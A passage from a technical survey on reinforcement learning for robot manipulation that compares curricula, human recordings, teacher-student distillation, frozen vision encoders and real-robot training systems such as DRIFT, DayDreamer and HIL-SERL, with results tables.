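*LEACL* (Heravi, Ouyang et al., 2026) compares a curriculum with dense rewards on longer household tasks. It gives a language model, GPT-4o mini, a task description such as "put the mug in the microwave and close it". The model divides the task into subtasks, lists what can vary in each, such as how far a drawer has to open, and orders examples of each subtask from easy to hard. An existing algorithm then chooses the practice tasks, and the robot receives a reward only for completing a subtask.

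The researchers also designed a curriculum and a set of dense rewards themselves. Each method had five training runs per task, and the average success rates were:

| Task | Final reward only | Subtasks without a curriculum | Human dense rewards | Human curriculum | Language-model curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 0% | 0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Put a bowl on a plate | 0% | 11.8% | 71.0% | 96.0% | 90.7% |
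| Put ketchup in a basket | 0% | 0% | 29.8% | 86.3% | 89.4% |
| Turn on a stove and put a pot on it | 0% | 8.2% | 21.1% | 79.7% | 60.6% |
| Put a mug in a microwave and close it | 0% | 0% | 0% | 89.0% | 75.9% |

Dividing the task worked only when the difficulty also varied within each subtask. Reaching a drawer handle and then grasping it are both short subtasks, but the grasp is still hard to discover when only a complete grasp earns a reward.

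The dense rewards did well on the drawer task and worse on the longer tasks, but the team that wrote them was also proposing the alternative. On the ketchup task, results with the dense reward varied enormously between runs, which suggests the reward could work but often didn't. Heravi and colleagues also report that a reward suited to a bowl could be counterproductive for a ketchup bottle.

The human curriculum took several rounds of revision. The language model's curriculum needed none and came close on most tasks, but the model chose from a vocabulary that people had written, with terms for relations such as a drawer being open by a given amount. The policies received the positions of the objects, not images. Each reward is sparse within its subtask, but together the subtask rewards give the robot the order of the steps, much like the reach, grasp and stack stages in the reward that Popov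 and colleagues wrote for Lego bricks.

### Replacing the reward with recordings of people

Human recordings can also provide guidance that would otherwise have to come from the reward. *PiHand* (Berndt, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with two others, using the same simulator, hands and physics. A pair of simulated hands has to pick up an unfamiliar object and move it along a given path.

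PiHand first trains policies to reproduce motion-capture recordings of people handling objects. The recordings supply 4,854 training sequences, including mirrored copies. PiHand then compresses these policies into one network that can generate plausible movements of hand and object together. For a new task, reinforcement learning makes limited adjustments to this network's output instead of controlling every joint from scratch.

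In the main task, PiHand's only reward term scores how closely the object follows its path. One comparison method controls the 102 joint angles directly. Another also learns from recordings, but only from the hand movements, without the objects. With the single reward term, neither had learned anything useful after six hours.

Berndt and colleagues therefore gave both comparison methods an extra reward and a curriculum of starting states. The robot earned the reward at the start of each attempt for bringing its hands to a recorded pose just before a grasp. The curriculum first took the hands and object from the same moment of the same recording, and at its final level took them from different recordings. PiHand trained at the final level from the beginning.

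| Method | Extra reward and curriculum | Success on new objects, first dataset | Success on new objects, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control of the joints | Yes | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| Knowledge of hand movements only | Yes | 60.0% | 59.5% |
| PiHand | No | 74.0% | 77.7% |

PiHand also matched the other methods' best result in about a tenth of the training time. Its reward and training were simpler, but it used far more human data about how to handle objects.

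The experiment also limits what we can conclude from AlphaNIST about curricula and starting states. Both comparison methods had varied starts and adjusted difficulty, yet recorded interactions still gave PiHand an advantage. The hands were human-like, with many more joints than a two-finger gripper, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that a grasp sampler is harder to build for such hands. PiHand has not been tested on real hands, and its path-following reward is dense, so the experiment doesn't directly compare recordings with AlphaNIST's method.

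### Is a bank of starting states guidance?

Varied starting states are arguably not guidance, because they don't tell the robot what to do. On AlphaNIST's website, Zhang and colleagues write that the bank supplies "starting states, not demonstrations". A demonstration contains the actions that lead from one situation to the next, which a robot given only starting states has to find for itself. Nor does the robot have to pass through any particular state. OmniReset's drawer policy, for example, stopped grasping. And if the finished robot has to cope with dropped, held and half-inserted parts anyway, starting from them is part of the task.

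However, the designers had to specify a grasp point and an assembly path for each task to create the nearly finished starts in *A Balanced Data Diet*. The path for a nut combines movement along the bolt with rotation, so the starts encode the fact that a nut advances by turning. A reward term for turning the nut would clearly be a hint, and these starts contain some of the same knowledge. When the designers removed these starts from the rod task, the robot learned nothing.

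If the goal is to assemble parts that begin loose on the table, starting some training episodes from other states is a form of guidance. How much human knowledge it contains depends on how the designers produced those states. OmniReset finds partly inserted positions by shaking a finished assembly loose, which requires only the goal and a simulator, whereas writing an assembly path by hand requires someone to understand the part.

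When the task is to move one rigid object to a known position, varied starting states can replace most of the per-task work of shaping a reward. A program can generate them from the object's shape and the goal, then reuse the same procedure for the next object, whereas someone has to retune a shaped reward for each task. This approach would be much harder to apply to cloth, two-handed work or anything that can't be undone.

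A designer who removes the shaped reward may still be helping in other ways. OmniReset allows larger steps in one direction of wrist rotation to encourage twisting, which is useful for table legs. It also gives the gripper's pads a friction coefficient of 100, so that almost any contact holds the object. *A Balanced Data Diet* tried more realistic values on the rod task and found that training was stable at 2 but not at 1.5 or below.

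## Can a robot learn to see from reward alone?

AlphaNIST's policy receives point clouds and OmniReset's reinforcement learner receives exact object positions, so neither has to find a peg in a camera image. A policy that learns from images has to find the objects and work out what to do with them. If it is trained only on reward, it has to learn both skills from a single number. QT-Opt learned to grasp from a success signal, but it needed more than half a million real grasps.

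### Why reward is a slow way to learn vision

A few dozen numbers can describe the exact state of the peg task. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, and the network that interprets them may have millions of adjustable weights. In a policy-gradient update, a single score scales the change to every weight, and early in training that score depends mostly on luck. If the arm happens to bump the peg into place, the update also reinforces whatever the vision network was responding to at the time, such as a shadow.

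In *When Should We Prefer State-to-Visual DAgger Over Visual Reinforcement Learning?*, Mu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested learning from images on 16 simulated tasks. On the harder tasks, a small network that received the exact state learned well from dense rewards, while a policy that received images struggled. It struggled even with an asymmetric critic, which receives privileged state while the policy receives only what the robot's sensors would provide. Mu and colleagues suspect that noisy gradients during exploration hinder the vision network, but they didn't test this.

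Averaging each update over more attempts reduces the noise, but images take up a lot of memory. *End-to-end RL Improves Dexterous Grasping Policies*, by Singh, Van Wyk and colleagues (2025, a different team from the one behind VICE-RAQ), reports memory use for a grasping task. A simulator can run 4,096 copies of the scene in 14 gigabytes when the policy receives exact state. With a depth camera, which records the distance to the surface at each pixel, 256 copies take 44 gigabytes, about 50 times as much memory per scene. If attempts are independent, an update based on one-sixteenth as many has about four times as much random error.

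### Shifting the picture

Around 2020, researchers found simple ways for agents to learn much faster from images, which narrowed the gap with learning from exact state. *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2022) describes the main ones.

Image augmentation randomly alters the training images, usually by cropping or shifting them. A method called RAD does only this, while DrQ makes two altered copies of each image and averages the returns predicted for them. A slightly shifted image still shows the same scene, so the predicted return should barely change, and the network has to stop relying on details that the shift disrupts.

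Auxiliary losses give the vision network a second training goal that doesn't depend on reward, so every image provides a training signal even if the robot never succeeds. CURL trains the network to produce similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image and different outputs for different images. SAC+AE trains it to compress an image and reconstruct it.

Li and colleagues tested whether auxiliary losses help once the images are augmented. On six simulated control tasks, 11 of 19 methods with such losses did no better than a baseline that only cropped its images, and no single loss did as well as RAD or DrQ. An automatic search over weighted mixtures of losses found one that did slightly better than RAD but worse than DrQ. On seven Atari games, however, a reconstruction loss helped overall and augmentation didn't.

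They also trained a small physical arm to move towards a target. It learned nothing useful without augmentation, and simple cropping beat both CURL and a mixture of losses found by the search. The main tests trained small vision networks during reinforcement learning, so they provide little evidence about large networks already trained on millions of photographs.

Augmentation is easy to add, but it still depends on human knowledge. Someone has to know that shifting the image by a few pixels doesn't change the right action, and has to choose how far to shift it. In one simulated running task, scores first rose and then fell as the cropping became stronger.

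### Copying a teacher that knows more

Teacher–student distillation avoids the problem by separating learning to act from learning to see. Mu and colleagues used a common version based on an algorithm called DAgger:

1. Reinforcement learning trains a teacher on exact state from the simulator.
2. The student, which receives images, acts in the simulator.
3. For every situation the student reaches, the program records what the teacher would do there.
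4. The student's network learns to reduce the squared difference between its actions and the teacher's.

The teacher's labels give the student far more information than a reward would. If each action is eight numbers, a 15-second attempt at 25 steps a second provides 3,000 target numbers, whereas a success signal provides at most one bit. The student also practises correcting its own mistakes, because the teacher labels situations the student's own actions led to.

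Mu and colleagues called a task easy if learning from exact state converged within four million steps, and hard otherwise. Distillation did much better than direct learning from images on the hard tasks and about as well or slightly worse on the easy ones. It also took less time on most tasks, because the teacher's training needs no images. But the teacher still has to learn from a reward. Half the tasks came from ManiSkill2, whose dense rewards Mu and colleagues describe as "meticulously engineered".

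The weakness of distillation is that the teacher may act on information the student doesn't have. In an example from Singh and colleagues, the robot's arm blocks the camera's view of an object. The teacher has the object's position, so it picks the object up without moving the arm out of the camera's view first. The student ought to move the arm first, but it can't learn to do so by copying the teacher.

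If the hidden object is equally likely to be to the left or the right of the gripper, the teacher moves left in half the cases and right in the other half, although the images are identical. A student that minimizes squared error learns the average of the two, so it moves in neither direction. A student that outputs probabilities goes the wrong way half the time.

Reinforcement learning on the student could discover a better solution. If a wrong guess ruins the attempt, guessing halves the average return. Moving the arm aside to look might take one second, or 25 steps, which reduces the return by only 22% when γ is 0.99. Looking first therefore earns a higher average return, though the robot still has to discover this by trial and error.

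Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, give a mathematical limit on the damage. Let b(s) be the probability that the true state is s, given everything the student has observed. The student's doubt at step h is

εₕ = E[1 − maxₛ b(s)]

which is zero when the student always knows the state. If the total reward of an attempt lies between 0 and 1, a student that guesses the state from b and does what the teacher would do there loses at most 2(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_H) compared with the teacher, where H is the number of steps.

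This guarantee is weak for long tasks. With 375 steps and a doubt of 1% at each, it limits the loss in return to 7.5, but the return can't fall by more than 1 anyway. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, the average doubt would have to be about 0.013%. In practice, many uncertainties are harmless because the teacher may do the same thing in all the states that the student can't tell apart. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) also proves that distillation can fail when the student lacks information, and gives a condition under which it works.

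Song and colleagues compared both approaches on simulated walking and running tasks. Distillation became less competitive as they added random motor noise, which makes the state harder to infer from past observations. Training the teacher with noise sometimes made it easier to copy.

### OmniReset's camera policy

Yin and colleagues recorded 80,000 simulated attempts by the policies from OmniReset and trained a camera policy to copy them. The camera policy received images from three cameras, and its vision network had already been trained to classify ImageNet photographs.

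| | Peg | Table leg | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher with exact positions, in simulation | 95% | 94% | 90% |
| Camera policy, in simulation | 55% | 44% | 84% |
| Camera policy, on the real robot | 85% | 56% | 15% |
| Camera policy, on the real robot, first try | 22% | 44% | 6% |

The camera policy succeeded about half as often as the teacher on the peg and the table leg. On the real robot, an attempt counted as a failure only if a person had to step in, so the robot could drop the peg and try again. The 85% success rate for the real peg therefore doesn't mean that the task was easier in reality than in simulation.

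The information gap may not be the main cause of the loss. The student learned from recordings of the teacher and never received corrections for its own mistakes, so small errors could build up. Yin and colleagues suggest adding DAgger or reinforcement learning from images.

They also trained the vision network to predict the object's pose, using the exact pose from the simulator as the label. Without this task, the policy sometimes failed to find or grasp the object. The OpenAI hand's vision network also learned from labelled poses rather than from reward.

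### Learning from depth and from blurry images

Singh and colleagues narrow the information gap by training the teacher on depth images. Their simulated robot arm, which has a four-fingered hand, had to grasp and lift 140 different objects.

Normally, each graphics processor (GPU) simulates some of the scenes and does some of the learning. Singh and colleagues used three GPUs for simulation and a fourth for learning, which raised the number of scenes with 160-by-120-pixel images from 4,096 to 8,400. All five training runs then reached the full range of randomized physical conditions, compared with one in five under the standard arrangement. With 320-by-240-pixel images, the standard arrangement could fit only 1,024 scenes and never learned the task. The new arrangement could fit 2,100, but only one run in five reached the full range.

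This is good evidence that reward can train a vision network for a complex hand, and that batch size had been a major obstacle. But the real robot used a student policy, which Singh and colleagues distilled from the depth policy and which takes images from a pair of colour cameras. They did this because generating realistic colour images during reinforcement learning would have taken too long. Depth can be calculated from two views, so in principle the student can get the same information as its teacher.

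The final policy grasped and put away 93% of objects on the real robot. An earlier policy, which used a colour camera and learned by copying a teacher with exact object positions, succeeded with 77%. Another earlier policy learned from the same kind of teacher but used a depth camera on the robot. It succeeded with 87%, the same as the new method without the extra scenes.

*Squint* (Almuzairee and Christensen, 2026) trains a policy directly on colour images and deploys it without a student. It saves memory and time by using tiny images. The simulator draws each image at 128 by 128 pixels, and the program averages neighbouring pixels to shrink it to 16 by 16. Each image then takes up one sixty-fourth of the memory, so the algorithm can store a million past steps on the GPU and learn from each one repeatedly.

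The vision network starts untrained and has only two convolutional layers, which scan the image for small patterns. It learns only from the critic's attempts to predict future reward. If recognizing the red cube improves the prediction, the network learns to recognize it. Both the critic and the policy work from images, and the policy also receives joint readings.

Squint learned eight tasks in which an inexpensive arm reaches for, lifts, places or stacks cubes and cans. After 15 minutes of training per task on one consumer GPU, it succeeded in 96% of simulated attempts on average. It learned about as fast as a similar algorithm that received the exact state. On the real arm, it succeeded in 73 of 80 trials, compared with 53 of 80 for a policy trained by distillation.

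Almuzairee and Christensen attribute some of this advantage to the camera being on the robot's wrist. The robot has to move its arm to see, and a teacher that already knows where everything is never demonstrates those movements.

Squint comes closest to showing that a robot can learn to see from reward alone. Its vision network had no pretraining and no labelled images, and no part of the learner received the exact state. However, its tasks need only coarse vision, and it did worse on the more precise ones, stacking a cube on a can in 6 of 10 real trials. The paper also doesn't list the terms of its rewards, so it is unclear whether a reward for success alone would have been enough.

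The policy also remained sensitive to lighting. When Almuzairee and Christensen stopped varying the colours during training, real-world successes fell from 73 to 58. The reward alone hadn't taught the network to ignore irrelevant colour changes, because doing so earned no extra reward in a simulator with constant colours.

### DRIFT: seeing through a frozen network

In *One Phase Is Enough* (November 2026), Marangola, Bronars and colleagues take on more precise tasks. Their system, DRIFT, uses reinforcement learning to train a camera policy directly, without a teacher, but it relies on a frozen, pretrained encoder rather than learning vision from scratch. The encoder is DINOv3, a vision network that Meta trained on a huge collection of natural images.

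DINOv3 divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 square patches and describes each one with 384 numbers. A single summary of the whole image wasn't precise enough for manipulation, but passing all 196 descriptions to the policy would have been slow. DRIFT condenses them with attention pooling. In simplified form, the output for a learned query q is

z = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ)

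where kᵢ and vᵢ are learned transformations of the description of patch i. The weights wᵢ add up to 1. If a query matches patches that contain the edge of a hole, those patches dominate the output. DRIFT uses several queries, and reward trains them together with the rest of the policy. The robot therefore learns from reward which parts of the image matter and how to respond to them, while the descriptions themselves come from DINOv3.

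Freezing the encoder also saves a lot of computation. The algorithm doesn't have to compute updates to DINOv3's 22 million weights, and it needs to run each batch of images through the encoder only once, even though it goes over the batch up to four times. Because DINOv3 was trained on real photographs, Marangola and colleagues could also use fast, less realistic graphics in the simulator.

DRIFT uses an asymmetric critic, needed only during training, that receives the exact positions and speeds of the objects, so it can predict returns without learning to see. If the fingers close around a peg that the camera can't see, this critic can raise its prediction immediately, and the algorithm reinforces the grasp. A critic limited to images might not raise its prediction until the robot lifts the peg. Unlike a teacher, the critic never provides a correct action, so the policy can still discover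 behaviour that suits its own camera.

Marangola and colleagues compared DRIFT with DAgger-style distillation, using the same policy network, images and amount of computation. The robot had to lift a cube, push a T-shaped block onto a target (Push-T), and insert a square peg into a hole with two millimetres of clearance. All training took place in simulation.

| Task | Method | Simulation | Real robot |
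|---|---|---|---|
| Peg insertion | DRIFT | 82.3% | 66.7% |
| | Distillation, frozen encoder | 78.5% | 23.3% |
| | Distillation, trainable encoder | 74.6% | 6.7% |
| Push-T | DRIFT | 99.3% | 76.7% |
| | Distillation, frozen encoder | 93.6% | 30.0% |
| | Distillation, trainable encoder | 92.1% | 16.7% |
| Lifting a cube | DRIFT | 99.7% | 100% |
| | Distillation, frozen encoder | 96.4% | 100% |

The policies were trained to lift a single black cube. In 80 real trials on four unfamiliar objects, DRIFT succeeded 88.8% of the time and distillation 50.0%.

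The information gap can't fully explain these results, because it would also have hurt the students in simulation, where they did almost as well as DRIFT. The policies differed more in how they handled unfamiliar conditions. In further simulated tests, the researchers changed the objects' weight and size, moved the goals, shifted the camera's view and pushed the gripper. Distillation lost about 42% of its success under these changes, while DRIFT lost 14%. Marangola and colleagues conclude that learning from outcomes produces more robust behaviour than copying actions, but their experiments don't show why.

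Each real-robot figure for peg insertion and Push-T comes from 30 trials. The gap between 20 and 7 successful insertions is too large to be explained by chance variation between trials. However, the researchers trained three policies per method, tried each five times on the robot, and reported results for the best. The table therefore compares each method's best policy and doesn't show how reliably either method produces a good one.

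### The choice of encoder

Marangola and colleagues also trained DRIFT on peg insertion with seven different frozen encoders, and tested the best three on the real robot:

| Frozen encoder | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small transformer | 82.2% | 66.7% |
| SigLIP2, larger transformer | 73.2% | 10.0% |
| DINOv3, larger convolutional network | 73.4% | 3.3% |

SigLIP2 is a Google network trained on images and their captions. All three policies had the same kind of reward and critic, and their success rates in simulation differed by only nine percentage points. But on the real robot, one policy inserted the peg in 20 of 30 trials, another in three, and the third in one.

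The encoder mattered at least as much as the choice between reinforcement learning and distillation. A distilled student with the best encoder succeeded in 23.3% of real insertions, more than DRIFT achieved with either of the other two encoders. Success in simulation did little to predict which encoders would fail on a real robot. The researchers had to test them on one to choose between them, so their selection is part of what made the system work.

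Whether freezing the encoder helps isn't settled. It helped the distilled students in DRIFT's comparison, but Yin and colleagues found that it made OmniReset's camera policy much worse. They also tried features from the DINO family and found no significant improvement. The two results on freezing don't directly contradict each other, because the studies used different encoders, simulated images and methods of training the student.

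### When learning without a teacher fails

Another system from November 2026 needed a teacher. Wu, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *SUGARv2*, trained a humanoid robot to pick up and carry objects using images from a camera on its head or body. They rewarded it for following synthetic recordings of how the robot, its hands and the object should move. Their average success rates over five simulated tasks were:

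| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from images, without a teacher | 0.0% |
| Distillation only | 41.4% |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 70.6% |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning with continued distillation | 91.0% |

All four versions had the same training budget. A dense reward and a critic with privileged state were not enough to get learning started from images. The failure may have more to do with Wu and colleagues' setup than with direct learning in general. Their vision network was trainable throughout, and they didn't try DRIFT's combination of a frozen encoder and attention pooling. A humanoid that has to walk and carry things is also harder to control than an arm fixed to a table.

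Distillation trained the policy until it sometimes succeeded, and reward then improved it beyond what copying could achieve. The designers also reduced the information gap by rewarding the teacher for keeping important objects in the camera's view, so the robot learned to look at them because of a human design choice.

### What DRIFT still gets from people

DRIFT removes the teacher, but much of the other structure remains:

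| Structure | What it supplies |
|---|---|
| Pretrained features | Descriptions of image patches, learned from natural images |
| Privileged critic | Exact object positions and speeds during training |
| Calibrated simulator | The real camera's position and lens properties, and joint settings fitted to recorded movements of the real arm |
| Segmentation masks | Exact labels for background pixels, which the program replaces with parts of about 27,000 natural images |
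| Task rewards | Guidance of unknown strength |

The masks are easy to overlook because the finished policy never receives them. The designers use them to change the background while leaving the objects alone, which teaches the network that the background doesn't matter. A learner with only a camera and a reward would have to learn this without that help.

The rewards are harder to assess because Marangola and colleagues don't list the reward terms. Their tasks use ManiSkill3, the successor to the collection whose dense rewards Mu and colleagues called meticulously engineered. Freitag and colleagues used ManiSkill3's existing dense rewards, so DRIFT's rewards are probably dense too. If so, they rely on exact object positions, and the robot did not learn from a success signal alone.

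### A fair test

To test whether reward alone can teach a robot to see, researchers would have to start the vision network from random weights, reward only success, give the critic the same images as the policy, and use no pose labels or segmentation masks. The task should also require precise vision, as peg insertion does, because Squint has shown that very blurry images are enough for a robot to lift a cube.

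If a robot failed to learn from pixels and reward alone, it would be hard to tell why without training a second learner on exact positions, with the same reward and starting states. If the second learner also failed, the problem would be exploration rather than vision. AlphaNIST's starting states would suit this comparison because they already make assembly learnable without a reward for progress.

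The researchers would also need to find out which kinds of help can replace one another. Testing every combination of random or pretrained weights, success or dense rewards, and image-based or privileged critics would require eight setups. With three training runs each, at DRIFT's 150 GPU-hours per run, that would take 3,600 GPU-hours for one task. The researchers should then test every trained policy on a real robot, because DRIFT's encoder test shows that success in simulation can be weak evidence that a policy has learned to see.

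## What does reinforcement learning on physical robots still rely on?

DRIFT, OmniReset and AlphaNIST all learned in simulators. A robot that practises on a real table doesn't need a model of friction or lighting, but it lacks four things that a simulator provides with little extra effort.

Reinforcement learning on physical robots still relies on human-engineered structure, such as automatic resets and access to the exact state. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) describes equipment that earlier projects added to provide these, including a motion-capture system, a sensor attached to a door, and a second robot that picked up fallen balls.

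A real robot also can't run copies of itself in parallel. AlphaNIST runs 64,000 simulated scenes at once, so each time its policy acts, it gets 64,000 steps of experience. One of the real robots described below learned to insert a computer memory card from 32,000 steps in total. Finally, failed attempts on a real robot wear out both the arm and the board.

### Learning without resets

Zhu and colleagues tried to do without resets, hand-written rewards and object tracking all at once. They first measured in simulation what each of these contributes. A three-fingered hand had to move an object to a target position and orientation, and the researchers counted the practice steps until the object was close to the target on average:

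| The learner receives | Reward | With resets | Without resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact positions | Hand-written | 200,000 | 500,000 |
| Exact positions | Learned from goal images | 700,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Camera images | Hand-written | 800,000 | Not reached |
| Camera images | Learned from goal images | Not reached | Not reached |

Each simplification made learning harder, and combining them made it harder still. With a hand-written reward, the robot could learn from images or without resets, but not both.

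The figures even overstate how well robots learn without resets. Policies trained this way did badly when Zhu and colleagues tested them from other starting positions. Once the robot had moved the object to the target, it stayed there and scored well, but it got little practice at bringing the object back from anywhere else. An ordinary reset prevents this by giving the robot practice in the situations it will have to handle. Choosing those situations takes human knowledge, even when the reset always produces the same ordinary scene.

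Earlier methods trained a second policy to return the scene to one chosen starting state. In Zhu and colleagues' system, R3L, the second policy disturbs the scene instead. The two policies alternate, each acting for a fixed number of steps. The first earns reward for reaching the goal, as judged by a classifier trained on goal images, plus a bonus for novelty. The second earns only the novelty bonus, so it keeps pushing the object into unfamiliar positions from which the first policy must recover.

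R3L passes each image through a network with fixed random weights, trains another network to predict the output, and uses the prediction error as the bonus. It also compresses images with an autoencoder, a network that learns by reconstructing them.

In simulation, only the full system, with both an autoencoder and a second policy, did well on all three tasks. Simpler versions could turn a valve or slide beads along a rod, but moving a free object required both. Without the autoencoder, the system interpreted the images poorly, and without the second policy, it failed from unfamiliar starting positions. A policy that returned the object to specific states gave very different results depending on which states the researchers had picked.

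Zhu and colleagues trained R3L on the real hand for the valve and bead tasks, without the autoencoder. The robot practised unattended, with a colour camera as its only sensor. It learned one task in about 5 hours and the other in about 17, but the paper is inconsistent about which task took longer. The bead policy succeeded in more than 80% of tests after about 20 hours, compared with 10% for random movements. Without the disturbing policy, the robot failed from most starting positions on both tasks.

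People still supplied 200 goal images per task, which took less than an hour to collect. The robot also always had something to practise on, because a mounted valve and beads on a rod can't roll out of reach. The free object, which needed both of R3L's additions, appeared only in simulation, where a box confined it. Applying R3L to the peg task would be harder still, because the second policy would have to pull the peg out of a tight hole, which random pushing is unlikely to do.

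### Practising inside a learned model

A robot can recover some of the simulator's advantages by building its own. Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022), in *DayDreamer*, applied an existing algorithm called Dreamer to four physical robots, with no simulator and no demonstrations. Dreamer trains a world model, a set of networks that predict what the robot's actions will lead to:

1. An encoder compresses the camera image and joint readings into a short code.
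2. A second network learns to predict the next code from the current one and the chosen action.
3. Two more networks learn to reconstruct the sensor readings and to predict the reward from the code. Reconstruction serves as an auxiliary loss.
4. The policy practises on sequences of predicted codes, each up to 16 steps long. A critic estimates the reward beyond the last step.
5. Meanwhile, the robot runs the latest policy, and its new experience improves the model.

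A model trained on the robot's experience can generate about 16,000 imagined sequences at once on a single graphics processor, and failures in them damage nothing. But that experience limits how good the model can be, so the robot still has to find its first rewards in the real world.

Two of the robots were arms that learned to move objects from one bin to another. One worked with three balls and moved 2.5 objects a minute after 8 hours. The other worked with a single soft object and moved it 3.1 times a minute after 10 hours. Wu and colleagues report these rates instead of success rates, and describe them as close to those of people steering the arms with a joystick. The arm with the balls acted twice a second and the other about once every two seconds, so they learned from roughly 58,000 and 18,000 actions. QT-Opt used about 800 robot hours, but its task was harder because it had to grasp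 objects it had never encountered.

Rainbow and PPO, two standard algorithms without a world model, failed at the ball task after the same amount of practice. They learned to grasp a ball and drop it straight back into the same bin.

That failure is partly a result of the reward, which was 1 for grasping an object, −1 for releasing it in the same bin and 10 for releasing it in the other. Wu and colleagues call this reward sparse because it is zero at most steps, but rewarding the grasp is a form of guidance. Because later rewards are discounted, the penalty for dropping a ball back in the same bin is slightly smaller than the reward for picking it up, so doing both still earns a little.

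The researchers also simplified the movements. The policy chose from a few fixed steps along each axis, and could move vertically only while holding an object. The gripper opened by itself above the correct bin. The reward needed no camera because a gripper that closes only partway must be holding something. Carrying objects back and forth removed the need for a reset, since every success set up the next attempt. To keep the soft object from getting stuck in corners, the researchers tied it to the gripper with a string, and the robot learned to pull the object out with the string before grasping it.

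The soft-object arm also showed an advantage of learning on the real robot. It had trained at night, and its performance collapsed when the morning sun cast sharp shadows, but it recovered after about five more hours of practice. Later work has moved towards prediction models trained on large datasets, and *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) treats DayDreamer as an early real-world example of the approach.

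### A person with a hand on the controls

The strongest results from training a policy for one task directly on a real robot came with much more human help. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system called HIL-SERL, which learns a new task as follows:

1. A person steers the robot to collect about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure. This takes around five minutes. A classifier trained on them provides a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise.
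2. The person records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. The robot practises. When it gets stuck or heads for trouble, the person takes over with a 3D mouse for a few moments and then lets go.
4. The algorithm, a relative of Q-learning, draws half of each training batch from the demonstrations and corrections and half from the robot's own practice, which also includes the corrections.

People correct the robot often at first, then less and less until it needs no help. Luo and colleagues advise against repeatedly steering the robot to success early on, because this teaches the critic to predict high returns from situations the policy can't yet handle, and training can become unstable.

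A fixed classifier like this one misled the robot in earlier experiments by Singh and colleagues. In HIL-SERL, the classifiers were usually more than 95% accurate on test images, and the team could add examples when they found mistakes. The demonstrations probably also help, because they draw the robot towards situations like those in the classifier's training data.

Other parts of the system also simplify the problem. The vision network is pretrained on ImageNet photographs, and people choose the cameras and crop the images around the relevant area. In tasks with a lot of contact, a low-level controller limits how hard the robot can push, so that random exploration doesn't damage anything. The policy receives the robot's position relative to where the attempt began, which helps it cope when the target moves. In grasping tasks, a small penalty discourages needless opening and closing of the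 gripper.

The memory-card task shows how much this narrows the search. The card is already in the gripper, whose starting pose varies by four centimetres in each horizontal direction and six degrees in rotation. Each attempt lasts at most 10 seconds. Training took an hour and a half, of which the 32,000 steps of practice made up about 53 minutes. The rest went on scripted resets, pauses and computation.

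HIL-SERL then succeeded in every test on every task. Luo and colleagues compared it with policies that learned by imitation:

| Task | Training time | Imitation | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Pick up a USB plug and insert it | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
| Fit the top panel of an IKEA shelf | 1 hour | 35% | 100% |
| Fit a car dashboard part with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
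| Thread a timing belt over two pulleys with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |
| Whip one block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 hour | 46% | 100% |

Each figure comes from 100 trials, so a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The imitation policies had the same number of practice episodes and a comparable amount of correction on all tasks except Jenga and the pan task. Corrections are impractical on those two, so the policies learned from 50 and 200 demonstrations, respectively.

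This comparison is the best evidence that the reward adds something to the human input. Averaged over all the tasks, imitation succeeded 49.7% of the time and took 9.6 seconds per attempt, while HIL-SERL took 5.4 seconds. Imitation doesn't train a policy to be faster than its teacher, whereas a discounted success reward favours finishing early. The robot also learned to recover from problems. When parts jammed in the dashboard task, it lifted both arms, broke contact and approached again. When it had gripped a USB plug badly, it let go and picked it up again.

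Luo and colleagues then removed the human input on three tasks:

| Version | Memory card | Dashboard | Pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations or corrections | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Full system | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without human input, the robot never succeeded, even though it still had pretrained vision, a success classifier, safe controls and a small workspace. On the dashboard task, even ten times the usual number of demonstrations didn't make up for the missing corrections. Corrections start from situations the robot has got itself into and needs help with, which a competent person's demonstrations mostly don't show.

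The experiment shows that a bare success signal was not enough for HIL-SERL to get started on these tasks, but the zeros don't prove that the tasks can't be learned from scratch. DayDreamer's arms learned without demonstrations, though they had several times as much practice, a reward for grasping and a much less precise task. Luo and colleagues point out that they didn't vary the conditions extensively or test the policies in unstructured surroundings, and that each new task requires training from scratch.

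One proposal to avoid starting over each time is to use finished policies to generate training data for large general-purpose robot models. Xu, Luo and two co-authors took up this idea in RLDG, which trains a general-purpose policy to copy behaviour learned through reinforcement learning. *VE2VF*, from 2026, combines the same kinds of human input.

### Improving a policy that already works

Since then, many researchers have reversed the order, starting with a vision-language-action model that can already attempt the task and then using reinforcement learning to make it faster and more reliable. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence did this for making espresso, folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes.

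The RECAP method uses the same reward for every task. Each step gives a reward of −1, except the last, which gives 0 if the attempt succeeded and a large penalty if it failed. People judge whether the attempt succeeded. The reward therefore favors finishing quickly and includes nothing specific to tasks involving coffee or cardboard.

The training goes through these steps:

1. The model learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations covering many tasks and robots, then from demonstrations of the task in question.
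2. The robot attempts the task, sometimes with a person ready to correct it.
3. A separate network, the value function, learns from all the attempts to predict how many steps remain until success.
4. RECAP compares these predictions with what happened next and marks each action as positive or negative. It always marks human corrections as positive.
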